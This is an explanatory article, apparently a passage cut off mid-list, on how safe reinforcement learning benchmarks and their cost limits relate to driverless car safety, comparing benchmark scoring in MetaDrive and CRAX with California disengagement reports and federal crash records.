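# How well safe reinforcement learning benchmarks predict the safety of driverless cars on the road

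## Background: constrained learning, driverless cars and what it means to predict safety

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks that yield one score for performance and another for harm. They often have driving in mind as one use. Driverless taxis already carry the public in American cities, and regulators keep records of how those cars fail. How well a benchmark score predicts a car's safety record depends on how researchers define the score and how much of a driverless car the benchmark leaves out.

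### Learning to drive by trial and error

A program driving a simulated car might have to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction without traffic lights. Several times a second, it receives the car's position and speed, and the distance and speed of each approaching car. It then picks an action, which is some amount of steering, braking or acceleration. The simulator advances one step and returns a number called the reward, which might include a little for each metre of progress and a bonus for clearing the junction. One attempt, from the approach to a completed turn, a crash or a time-out, is called an episode.

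The policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. Its choices are close to random at first, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. This takes a great many attempts. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each method for 500 million steps in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks.

A driving policy rewarded only for progress will learn to hurry. The designer can subtract a penalty for each collision, but has to decide in advance how many metres of progress a collision is worth. A penalty that is too small leaves some collisions worthwhile for the time they save, while one that is too large may stop the car from ever entering a junction. Tomilin and colleagues cite the burden of choosing this penalty as a reason to state safety as a separate constraint.

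### The constrained problem

The standard form of that idea is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states (the situations), a set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows when the car takes a given action. Each step brings a reward r and, separately, a cost c, which is zero or more. In the left turn, c might be 1 on every step in which the car touches another vehicle or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. The last ingredient is the cost threshold d. The problem is then to find the policy that will

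> maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where T is the number of steps in the episode and E stands for the expected value: the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce, given the randomness of traffic, starting positions and the policy's own choices.

Many training methods handle the constraint with a multiplier, λ. They maximise expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds d, and they raise λ while the cost is too high. Training thus sets the penalty for a collision, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. But these methods adjust λ using only the average excess. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that two policies with the same average cost therefore have the same effect on λ, however differently their costs are spread across episodes. With neural networks, the method doesn't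 guarantee that even the average will end up under the threshold.

The threshold can be lenient. Both papers set d at 25, and Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe when its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's tasks last up to 1,000 steps, so a policy that breaks a single rule on one step in forty can still meet the limit.

### An average limit permits rare disasters

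Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the gap with a policy that runs up no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten:

If 90 episodes each have a cost of 0 and 10 each have a cost of 100, the average cost is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10, which is under the limit of 25. The average cost of the worst ten episodes is (10 × 100) / 10 = 100, four times the limit.

The bad episodes can be much rarer and much worse. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode per thousand, and zero in the rest, has an average cost of 1. A test of 128 episodes would include no bad episodes about 88% of the time.

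The same gap appears in trained policies, not only in invented numbers. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard methods on a task in which a simulated robot steers round hazards to a goal. One of them, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO also earned a reward of only 2.9. The three methods with the highest rewards earned about 25, but their average costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the limit. These are robot tasks with only three or four training runs per method, so the results don't show how often the gap would arise in driving.

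Driving researchers have raised the same concern. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, train policies for junctions without signals and argue that objectives based on averages can overlook rare but catastrophic outcomes. *SteinGate* (2026) argues more generally that a limit on expected cost is not enough in many safety-critical applications.

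A limit on the average can still make unsafe episodes rare if the threshold is low enough. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives an inequality that shows this. If every unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A policy that truly met a threshold of 0.001 would therefore have an unsafe step in at most one episode per thousand. At a threshold of 25, the inequality doesn't restrict the probability at all, since no probability exceeds 1. The size of the usual threshold is therefore as much of a problem as the averaging.

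Wachi and colleagues describe seven ways to write the safety constraint, several of them much stricter than a limit on the average. The table shows the main types, along with the worst-tenth measure, applied to the policy from the calculation above.

| What the constraint limits | Result for the example policy |
|---|---|
| Average cost per episode, at most 25 | Passes, at 10 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, at most 25 | Fails, at 100 |
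| Probability of any unsafe event in an episode | 10%, so it passes only if the designer tolerates 10% or more |
| Cost of every episode, at most 25 with probability 1 | Fails |
| Cost of every step, zero with probability 1 | Fails |

The last two rows are worst-case constraints, so good episodes or steps cannot make up for a bad one. Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless describe the limit on expected cost as the most widely adopted form. Much of its popularity is due to convenience. Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so the same training methods work for both, whereas researchers find limits on probability hard to solve directly and mostly approximate them. Strictness can also cause problems on the road. Li and colleagues note that fixed, conservative safety filters can make a car brake too early and yield too much, which is a nuisance at a busy junction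 and may create other risks.

### What a driverless car consists of

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. This paraphrases the definition in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, adopted in April 2026. "All of the driving" covers steering, braking, watching the road, responding to objects and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. The set conditions, such as particular roads, hours or weather, are the system's operational design domain. Driver-assistance features that need a person's constant attention do not count as an ADS. Some ADSs still need a person ready to take over when the system signals, while in others everyone on board is a passenger.

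Deployment, in California law, means operation on public roads outside a testing programme. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary passenger car must first log at least 50,000 autonomous test miles across the intended operating conditions. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Driverless deployment here means public service with no human driver in the vehicle, since a deployed car may still have a person in the driver's seat. In September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Alphabet's Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California that month.

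The safety of such a service depends on much more than a policy. Sensing turns camera, radar and laser signals into a picture of what is around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning chooses a path among them, using maps that supply lanes, signs and the car's location. When the car meets a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant can send it information or a revised task. The rules treat a person who steers or brakes from a distance separately, as a remote driver. A fleet operation inspects, repairs and dispatches the cars. The California DMV requires the safety case to cover maintenance, the training of remote staff, the delay on the link between car and assistant, and the response to incidents.

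Any of these parts can fail while the driving policy is sound. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which a diagnostic function could misread as a mismatch in the car's location. A better policy would not have helped, because the ADS had already stopped driving.

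A benchmark usually tests one policy or one training method in isolation. By default, the simulated robots in *CRAX* receive a list of numbers describing their own motion and nearby objects, and Tomilin and colleagues found that learning safe behaviour from camera images remains largely unsolved. They train each method ten times from different random starting points and average the results. This is good practice for comparing methods, but the published score therefore describes a training method rather than any single policy that a company could install in a car. A given company's cars may not use reinforcement learning at all.

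### Three senses of "predict"

A claim that a benchmark predicts safety could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a benchmark predicts safety could mean that systems that score better on the benchmark are safer on the road. Checking this requires benchmark and road results for several systems, and a measure of how well the two rankings agree. The usual measure is the rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to -1 for reversed ones. The claim could instead mean that the benchmark predicts how many crashes or injuries to expect per million miles, or which mistakes a system will make and in what circumstances.

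Suppose that policy A collides in 2 of every 100 simulated episodes and policy B in 6, and that each episode covers half a mile. On the road, cars with policy A crash once per million miles and cars with policy B crash three times per million miles. The benchmark ranked the policies correctly but overestimated both crash rates by a factor of 40,000. For policy A, 2 collisions in 50 simulated miles is equivalent to 40,000 per million. If the simulated cars mostly hit crossing traffic, while the real ones mostly brake hard and are hit from behind, the benchmark also predicted the wrong type of crash.

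A test can also reveal a weakness without predicting a failure rate or ranking systems by safety. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly. A simulated test with dark signals might have revealed that weakness in advance. It would have given no rate, because the test would not measure how often power cuts happen, and no ranking unless other companies' systems were given the same test. A simulator can also produce the right crash rate through errors that cancel out, such as other drivers who are too careful and a simulated car that is too clumsy.

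Benchmark results come closest to supporting claims about how methods rank, because benchmarks are designed for comparison. Even so, a ranking can be fragile. On the robot task above, Tetteh and Fleming report the average cost and the worst-tenth cost of five methods, and the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.4. The two rankings match exactly if CPO is excluded, which has the lowest average cost but the second-highest worst-tenth cost. Five methods are too few to generalise from, but both measures come from the same episodes in the same simulator, so agreement should be more likely here than in almost any other comparison.

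Which sense matters depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two training methods may need only their ranking, while one deciding what to fix needs to know what kind of failure to expect. A regulator deciding whether cars may carry the public needs a crash rate and some idea of how severe the crashes will be. Converting cost per episode into a rate of harm per mile requires working out how often each simulated situation arises on real roads.

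### The public records

Five kinds of public record show what has gone wrong on the road.

- Disengagement reports were yearly filings in which companies testing in California listed the occasions when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety; the state dropped the requirement in April 2026, as the California State Assembly explains.
- Crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which requires them under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) when an ADS was in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash to its end and the harm or damage meets set criteria.
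- Investigations are inquiries by NHTSA into a possible safety defect, and they can begin from incidents in which nobody crashed.
- Recalls are formal filings in which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and its remedy, which for an ADS is usually a software update.
- Permit orders are decisions by a licensing authority to suspend, revoke or restrict a company's permission to operate, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists fleet size, location, speed and weather among the things that the department can now limit.

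## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks count as unsafe driving

Most safe RL benchmarks contain no roads. Researchers developed their methods on simulated robots and then applied the same scoring to simulated cars. The benchmarks differ widely in what they score as unsafe and in how much of it they allow.

### Robots in arenas

OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), place a small robot in an arena where it has to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of object that bring a cost in Safety-Gymnasium: marked hazard areas, solid pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called "gremlins". *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes other tasks in which the robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when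 it exceeds a speed threshold. Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) has shorter episodes and similar rules. Its robots, one of which is a car, incur a cost for leaving a safe region and, in some tasks, for going too fast.

CRAX also has speed limits, which Tomilin and colleagues set at 100%, 75% or 50% of the speed the same robot reaches when trained without regard to cost. For a four-legged robot, these are 2.62, 1.97 or 1.31 metres per second. The limits adjust the difficulty of a task and don't depend on stopping distance or on who else is nearby. Some of the CRAX hazards are graded, so that brushing the edge adds less cost than crossing the middle. The driving tasks described below don't grade hazards this way.

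The CRAX results show that whether a method counts as safe depends heavily on the cost limit. On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, a method that ignored cost incurred under 25 units of it per episode. PPO-Lagrangian, the basic multiplier method, met the limit in 96% of tasks across all levels but had the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of 24. P3O met the limit in 71% and had the highest reward in 8.

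### Roads, traffic and observations in the driving tasks

Three driving benchmarks for safe RL use the same simulator, MetaDrive. It builds a road network by randomly joining straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and four-way junctions (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *MetaDrive*). Its designers chose speed over realistic graphics because RL needs so many attempts.

The safe-exploration task scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles over the roads. The other cars follow fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. The rules draw on the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the car in front. Because these cars react to the learning car, one may brake in time to prevent a crash when the learning car cuts in.

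The policy receives 240 distances to the nearest objects around the car, like the readings of a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. It also receives the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road edges, and the position of the next checkpoints on its route, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image.

The car earns a reward of one point per metre of progress along the lane, a speed bonus of up to 0.1 per step at 80 km/h, and 10 points for arriving. An episode that ends in a crash or off the road loses 5 points, although in this task a collision doesn't end the episode. The cost is 1 for each step in which the car collides with a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building, and the limit is 1 per episode. Speeding adds no cost, so going faster earns more unless it leads to a collision. Li, Peng and colleagues test the trained policies on generated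 maps that they didn't use in training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, use the same simulator and similar observations but double the traffic density. Their cost is 1 for any step in which the car collides or is off the road, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps. They argue that a driving policy should keep its cost as close to zero as possible, since any inadmissible behaviour could be catastrophic, and they criticise older software for its non-zero thresholds. Their own limit for most methods is 0.1, applied to a discounted total in which a cost counts about 1% less for each step before it occurs. They describe no separate set of test roads.

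Zhang and colleagues also include a task called SpeedLimit, in which a small four-wheeled car earns reward for driving along an avenue and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The avenue has no traffic, so the task tests only whether a method can train the car to obey a simple rule that conflicts with its reward.

The third benchmark tests offline RL, in which a method learns from recorded episodes instead of by trial and error. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) supplies 9,000 recorded MetaDrive episodes for nine tasks, which combine easy, medium and hard roads with sparse, medium and dense traffic. The recordings come from other safe RL policies, not human drivers. Those policies were trained under various cost limits, so the recordings include both careful and reckless driving.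 After training, the new policy drives new episodes of the same task.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes the aim of these nine tasks as reaching a destination without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. That description doesn't mention speed, so any claim about speeding based on these tasks needs to be checked against the cost function in the released code.

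### How training uses the cost

The multiplier λ, introduced above as an adjustable penalty, is a Lagrange multiplier. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, training repeats these steps:

1. The policy drives, and the program stores the reward and cost of every step.
2. One neural network learns to predict the total future reward of an action, and another learns to predict its total future cost.
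3. The program shifts the policy towards actions with a higher value of predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost.
4. The program updates the multiplier by the rule below, where C is the average predicted cost, d is the limit and η is a small step size.

> new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

Suppose the limit is 1, the step size is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. An early policy has an average cost of 6, so each round adds 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05 to λ. A risky overtaking move gains 2 points of reward and adds 4 to the expected cost. At the start its net value is 2 − 0 × 4 = 2, and the policy learns to overtake. If the average cost stays at 6 for ten rounds, λ reaches 0.5 and the net value falls to 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. After one more round the net value is −0.2, so the move is no longer worth making.

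λ can also fall. Once the average cost drops to 0.5, λ decreases by 0.005 per round, and the reward for overtaking eventually outweighs its penalty again. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes training oscillate and that the results are sensitive to the step size. They let the policy learn 30 times as fast as the multiplier. A common refinement, the PID Lagrangian, damps the oscillation by setting λ from the current excess cost, the excess accumulated so far and the latest rise.

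A policy that is under the limit can therefore earn more reward by taking more risks, and Tomilin and colleagues describe some very cautious policies as underusing their safety budget. Using up the budget is reasonable for a robot that loses a little time in a hazard area. If a car does the same, the argument that it is safe depends entirely on the choice of limit.

Reward shaping instead subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate. CPO restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. A safety layer replaces a risky action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe, and Recovery RL switches to a second, cautious policy when the predicted risk is too high. Zhang and colleagues propose exact penalty optimisation, which applies a large fixed penalty only to the part of the predicted cost above the limit. All these methods depend on the same cost signal,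 so none learns to avoid a hazard that the signal leaves out.

### Published results, old and new

Li, Peng and colleagues trained each online method for 500,000 steps and repeated every experiment five times. In the table, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are general-purpose training methods. The methods in the last two rows learned only from recorded human driving.

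| Method | Episodes in which the car arrived | Average cost per episode (limit 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with reward shaping | 80% | 3.38 | 327 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 71% | 1.90 | 324 |
| PPO with reward shaping | 21% | 3.33 | 197 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 48% | 1.82 | 270 |
| CPO | 21% | 1.71 | 194 |
| Imitation of human driving | 1% | 1.00 | 102 |
| Offline RL on human driving | 11% | 6.82 | 156 |

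None of the three safe RL methods met the limit of 1. Only imitation did, and its policy almost never reached the destination. The multiplier cut SAC's unsafe steps by 44% with a modest loss of arrivals. That result is useful for comparing training methods, but even with the multiplier, SAC averaged nearly two unsafe steps per short drive.

In SafeRL-Kit's denser traffic, arrival rates ranged from 68% to 78% and average costs from 3.3 to 14.2, with Recovery RL highest on both. On SpeedLimit, an unconstrained method broke the speed limit on nearly every step, while exact penalty optimisation averaged 5.4 violations per episode.

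These figures are now mainly of historical interest. SafeDreamer, a method by Huang and colleagues, has the highest arrival rate among later results on a MetaDrive driving task. It learns a model of its surroundings and trains the policy partly on drives simulated by that model. It arrived in all ten test runs, with an average cost of 2.2, compared with an arrival rate of 72% and an average cost of 14.1 for PPO with reward shaping. The test conditions were unusually favourable, as explained below.

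Progress on the offline tasks is easier to follow because researchers report results on a common scale. Normalised reward runs from roughly 0 for the worst recorded return for the task to 1 for the best. Normalised cost is the episode cost divided by the limit, so a value below 1 counts as safe. In the original tests by Liu and colleagues, the method with the lowest cost, CPQ, averaged 0.05 on three representative driving tasks, but its reward was −0.06 because it had learned not to go anywhere. The best of the safe methods, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), had a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.59.

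Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did much better in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first learns which actions seem safe from the recordings, then looks for the most rewarding of them. It averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.29 over all nine tasks and counted as safe on each one. Its reward was 0.93 or 0.94 on the medium roads but only 0.50 to 0.54 on the hard roads. Costs still vary widely with the choice of method. In *DexDICE* (2026), the costs of eleven entries on the medium road with sparse traffic range from 0.05 to 2.16.

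### What the word "safe" covers

A normalised cost of 0.29 means that the policy incurs about five cost units per episode. Koirala and colleagues test each task at limits of 10, 20 and 40 cost units, divide the cost by the limit, and average the three results. Their method ignores the limit, so its policy has the same underlying cost each time. The average of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40 is 0.058, and 0.29 / 0.058 = 5. On the hard road with medium traffic, where the normalised cost is 0.57, the policy incurs nearly ten cost units.

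Five units of cost per episode would count as safe in CRAX and the offline tasks, but would be five times the limit in MetaDrive's original task. Huang and colleagues call a limit of 25 standard practice in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, but use 2 for tasks with camera images. They avoid zero because small errors in the predicted cost would make every plan look unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues defend an adjustable limit by arguing that perfect safety is sometimes unattainable in traffic, for instance because pedestrians are unpredictable. That is a fair argument against a limit of zero, but it doesn't support a limit anywhere near 25.

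Averages over tasks can also hide failures. In the comparison by Koirala and colleagues, CDT has an average normalised cost of 0.80 over the nine driving tasks, which looks safe, but its cost on the medium road with dense traffic is 2.41.

The driving costs also don't reflect severity. In MetaDrive's safe-exploration task, scraping a traffic cone and hitting a vehicle each add 1 per step, regardless of the speed of the impact or who caused it. A policy could halve its cost by learning to avoid cones while hitting just as many cars, and its safety score would improve.

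Counting cost at each time step distorts the total further. A car that scrapes along a barrier for 20 steps incurs a cost of 20, while a violent crash that separates the vehicles after one step incurs a cost of 1. Counting each collision once would give both a cost of 1. Li, Peng and colleagues describe their cost both ways. Their general account of the reward and cost gives it as 1 "at each time step", but their account of the task says a crash is recorded with a cost of 1. Readers can't tell from the average cost alone how many separate collisions occurred.

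In the safe-exploration task, the car carries on after a collision, so an episode can include several crashes and still count as a successful arrival. *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) uses a stricter measure that is much closer to what a passenger would call a safe trip. The car must arrive without a collision, without leaving the road and with a total cost of zero.

### Tests on familiar roads

Huang and colleagues trained and tested their MetaDrive policy on the same road, randomizing only the positions of the other vehicles. The policy reached its destination in all ten test runs, which shows that the method can learn one road but gives no evidence about how it would do on others. Ten runs is a small sample even for that road.

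When Li, Peng and colleagues trained policies on only a few maps, the safety cost was low on those maps and high on new ones. The gap narrowed as they added training maps. *Beyond Safe Execution* trains its policy on ten scenarios, then on twenty different ones, and evaluates it on those same twenty, so the policy has already seen the scenarios it is tested on.

Test scenarios sometimes overlap with training scenarios by accident. MetaDrive selects a scenario by dividing a seed number by the size of the scenario pool and taking the remainder. With a pool of 100, seed 1,042 gives scenario 42, which the policy may already have seen in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports this fault. In its first run, seemingly new test seeds produced training scenarios, and both methods it compared had a catastrophe rate of about 40%. Increasing the pool to 10,000 removed the repetition and changed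 the results.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also found overlap, and says its MetaDrive results should be taken as applying only to familiar conditions. It further reports that a simulator left open between episodes retains some of its state, so one test can affect the next. Two groups of policies with the same training set-up differed by 11.5 percentage points in their catastrophe rates, which is larger than many published differences between methods.

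### From cost per episode to collisions per mile

A cost per episode becomes a collision rate only with some extra information:

> collisions per mile = (C × s) / (n × L)

Here C is the average cost per episode, s is the share of that cost from the kind of collision being counted, n is the average number of steps that one collision adds to the cost, and L is the average distance driven per episode in miles. If some episodes end early, L is shorter than the route, so using the full route length underestimates the rate.

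SAC with the Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 1.90 in MetaDrive. The distance isn't in the table of results, but the reward of 324 gives an estimate, on three assumptions:

- The reported reward contains no deduction for cost.
- The 71% of episodes that arrived earned the bonus of 10, and the rest ended with between 0 and −5. The average contribution is then 6 or 7 points, which leaves about 318 for progress and speed.
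- Each simulated step lasts 0.1 seconds. The speed bonus then adds about 4.5% to the point per metre, so the distance is 318 / 1.045 = 304 metres, or 0.19 miles.

The values of s and n are unknown, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumption about the cost | s | n | Collisions per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is a separate collision | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Each collision lasts five steps | 1 | 5 | 2 |
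| As above, and a fifth of the cost comes from hitting vehicles, the only collisions counted | 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 |

Even the lowest figure is equivalent to 400,000 vehicle collisions per million miles. That is not a fair estimate for real driving, because the task deliberately includes far more obstacles than ordinary roads have. The calculation is more useful for judging the limit. On a drive of this length, if each collision adds one unit, one collision per million miles corresponds to a limit of about 0.0000002 per episode, while the limits in use are between 0.1 and 40.

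Distance can change the ranking too. The four lowest costs per episode in the MetaDrive table are for imitation (1.00), CPO (1.71), PPO with the multiplier (1.82) and SAC with the multiplier (1.90). With the same estimate of distance, these become about 16, 15, 11 and 10 cost units per mile, which reverses the order. The policies with the lowest cost per episode had driven less. Cost without distance is therefore a poor basis for comparison, although the new order isn't firm either, because the differences between training runs were large, especially for CPO.

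### What the driving tasks leave out

Li, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that MetaDrive's generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists. Scores on these scenes therefore don't support any claim about the safety of people outside a vehicle.

Many kinds of bad driving add no cost unless they lead to a collision or take the car off the road. Examples are following another car at a distance of one metre, cutting in sharply and braking hard for no reason. The simulator can include traffic lights, but running a red light adds no cost. Stopping in a live lane adds none either, and a policy that barely moves can score very well. Driving benchmarks from outside safe RL, such as nuPlan and NAVSIM, score some near misses.

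The observations come directly from the simulator, so the policy usually has no misread sensor, wrong map or lost connection to deal with either.

| Benchmark | What adds cost | Constraint on speed | Limit per episode | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Hazard areas, pillars, vases, moving objects | Yes, in Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks | 25 by convention | Robot arenas |
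| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Leaving a safe region | Yes, in some tasks | Varies between studies | Robot arenas |
| CRAX | Hazards, leaving an area, excess height, forbidden ground contact | Yes, at 50% to 100% of the robot's unconstrained speed | 25 | Robot arenas and courses |
| MetaDrive safe exploration | Hitting a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building | None, and the reward rises with speed | 1 | Generated maps kept out of training |
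| SafeRL-Kit, MetaDrive task | Any collision, leaving the road | None | 0.1 for most methods, discounted | No separate test roads described |
| SafeRL-Kit, SpeedLimit | Exceeding the speed limit only | Yes, 1.5 metres per second | 0.1 for most methods, discounted | One avenue without traffic |
| Nine offline MetaDrive tasks | Hitting vehicles, leaving the road | Not in the task description cited above | 10, 20 and 40 | New episodes of the same nine tasks |

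## What disengagement reports can and cannot show

Until this year, California's yearly count of disengagements was the closest public equivalent to a benchmark's measure of safety violations. The count came with the number of miles driven, which most benchmark results lack. Claims Journal (2020) called the count the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

### What companies had to file

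The requirement began in 2014 and applied to every company with a testing permit, with or without test drivers in its cars. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covers three situations: when the technology detects a failure, when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate control, and, in a driverless car, when the safety of the occupants or the public requires someone to deactivate the system. It does not cover a driver switching the system off at the end of a shift.

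For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, who or what initiated it, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also reported each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

The descriptions in disengagement reports are often very short, as the examples in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) show. Apple's "Motion planning timed out" describes a planning fault, and Uber's "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" describes a driver's precaution, but Waymo's "Disengage for a software discrepancy" could refer to almost any part of the system. Companies also reuse their wording. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 entries for 2023.

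Zhang, Yang and Zhou trained a language model to extract causes from the reports for 2014 to 2020. The table groups 9,511 disengagements by cause.

| Cause | Disengagements | Share | Initiated by the test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (carrying out the planned movement) | 2,362 | 25% | 97% |
| Planning | 2,198 | 23% | 65% |
| Test driver's discomfort or precaution | 1,534 | 16% | 100% |
| Perception | 1,320 | 14% | 76% |
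| General system faults | 989 | 10% | 57% |
| Other drivers and vehicles | 338 | 4% | Nearly 100% |
| Localization and mapping | 327 | 3% | 68% |
| Environment | 223 | 2% | 83% |
| Other | 220 | 2% | 96% |

These shares depend heavily on which entries the researchers include. Zhang, Yang and Zhou left out Apple and Uber, whose entries repeat the same text many times, and all descriptions of fewer than five words. In their sample, test drivers initiated 82% of disengagements, and control problems caused 25%. In an earlier analysis of the California reports, cited by Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, test drivers initiated 25% of disengagements, and control problems caused 7%.

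The stated cause may also be only a symptom. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a bad route, which could come from the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data. You would need the company's own logs to tell which. Ward attributes 1,926 of the entries from 2023 to wrong predictions that led to an unsatisfactory plan for the car's movement. A benchmark designer can use that as a broad category, but it is much less useful as a source of test cases. Ward cites an attempt to turn the reports into simulated scenarios, which found that many entries had too little information to reconstruct the situation.

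### The last annual report

The final set of reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The total a year earlier was 4.5 million. Nearly half of the latest miles, 4.192 million, were driverless.

The department states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They exclude tests in simulation, on private roads and in other states. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements in deployed service.

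Disengagement reports leave out deployed service, which makes up most of the driving. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together reported about 22.6 million test miles for the three reporting years covering that period, so at least about 39 million of Waymo's miles are not in the reports.

### Why the rate is a poor measure of safety

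The number of disengagements depends on how readily drivers take over. Suppose two companies test identical cars, which would hit something 10 times per million miles if no driver took over. Company A's drivers take over at the first doubt, 500 times per million miles, and prevent 95% of the collisions. Company B's drivers wait longer, take over 50 times per million miles, and prevent 70%. Company A then reports ten times as many disengagements as company B but has 0.5 collisions per million miles, compared with 3 for company B.

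The legal definition narrows this difference only a little, since each company judges which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company's disengagement rate can also change without any change in its cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagements may become rarer because drivers come to trust the system.

Disengagement rates also depend on where a company tests. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, and its rate rose from 0.033 to 0.126 per 1,000 miles, according to the news site TechYes. Waymo attributed the rise to the introduction of a new vehicle. An analyst quoted by Inside Autonomous Vehicles suspected instead that the company had done more of its testing in San Francisco, among dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. The reports can't show which explanation is right. They give the type of road for each disengagement but don't divide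 the mileage by type of road, so nobody outside the company can calculate separate rates for city streets and freeways. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) recommended adding details of the test area for this reason.

Companies also had a reason to report few disengagements, because they used the figures in their publicity. Waymo (2019) announced a rate of one per 11,017 miles for 2018 and described it as a 50% reduction. Yet most companies, including Waymo and Cruise, have called the reports misleading, according to The Robot Report. Song and colleagues matched crash reports to disengagement reports and found that some takeovers before a crash were missing from the latter. This doesn't prove concealment, since a company may have thought that a takeover fell outside the definition of a disengagement, but takeovers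 just before a crash are the most important kind to include in a safety record.

### Simulating what the car would have done

A takeover that prevents a crash leaves no crash report, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out. To judge the system without its test driver, someone has to estimate what would have happened next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. For each takeover, they followed these steps:

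1. They started a simulation from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and ran the software version that was in the car at the time.
2. They checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

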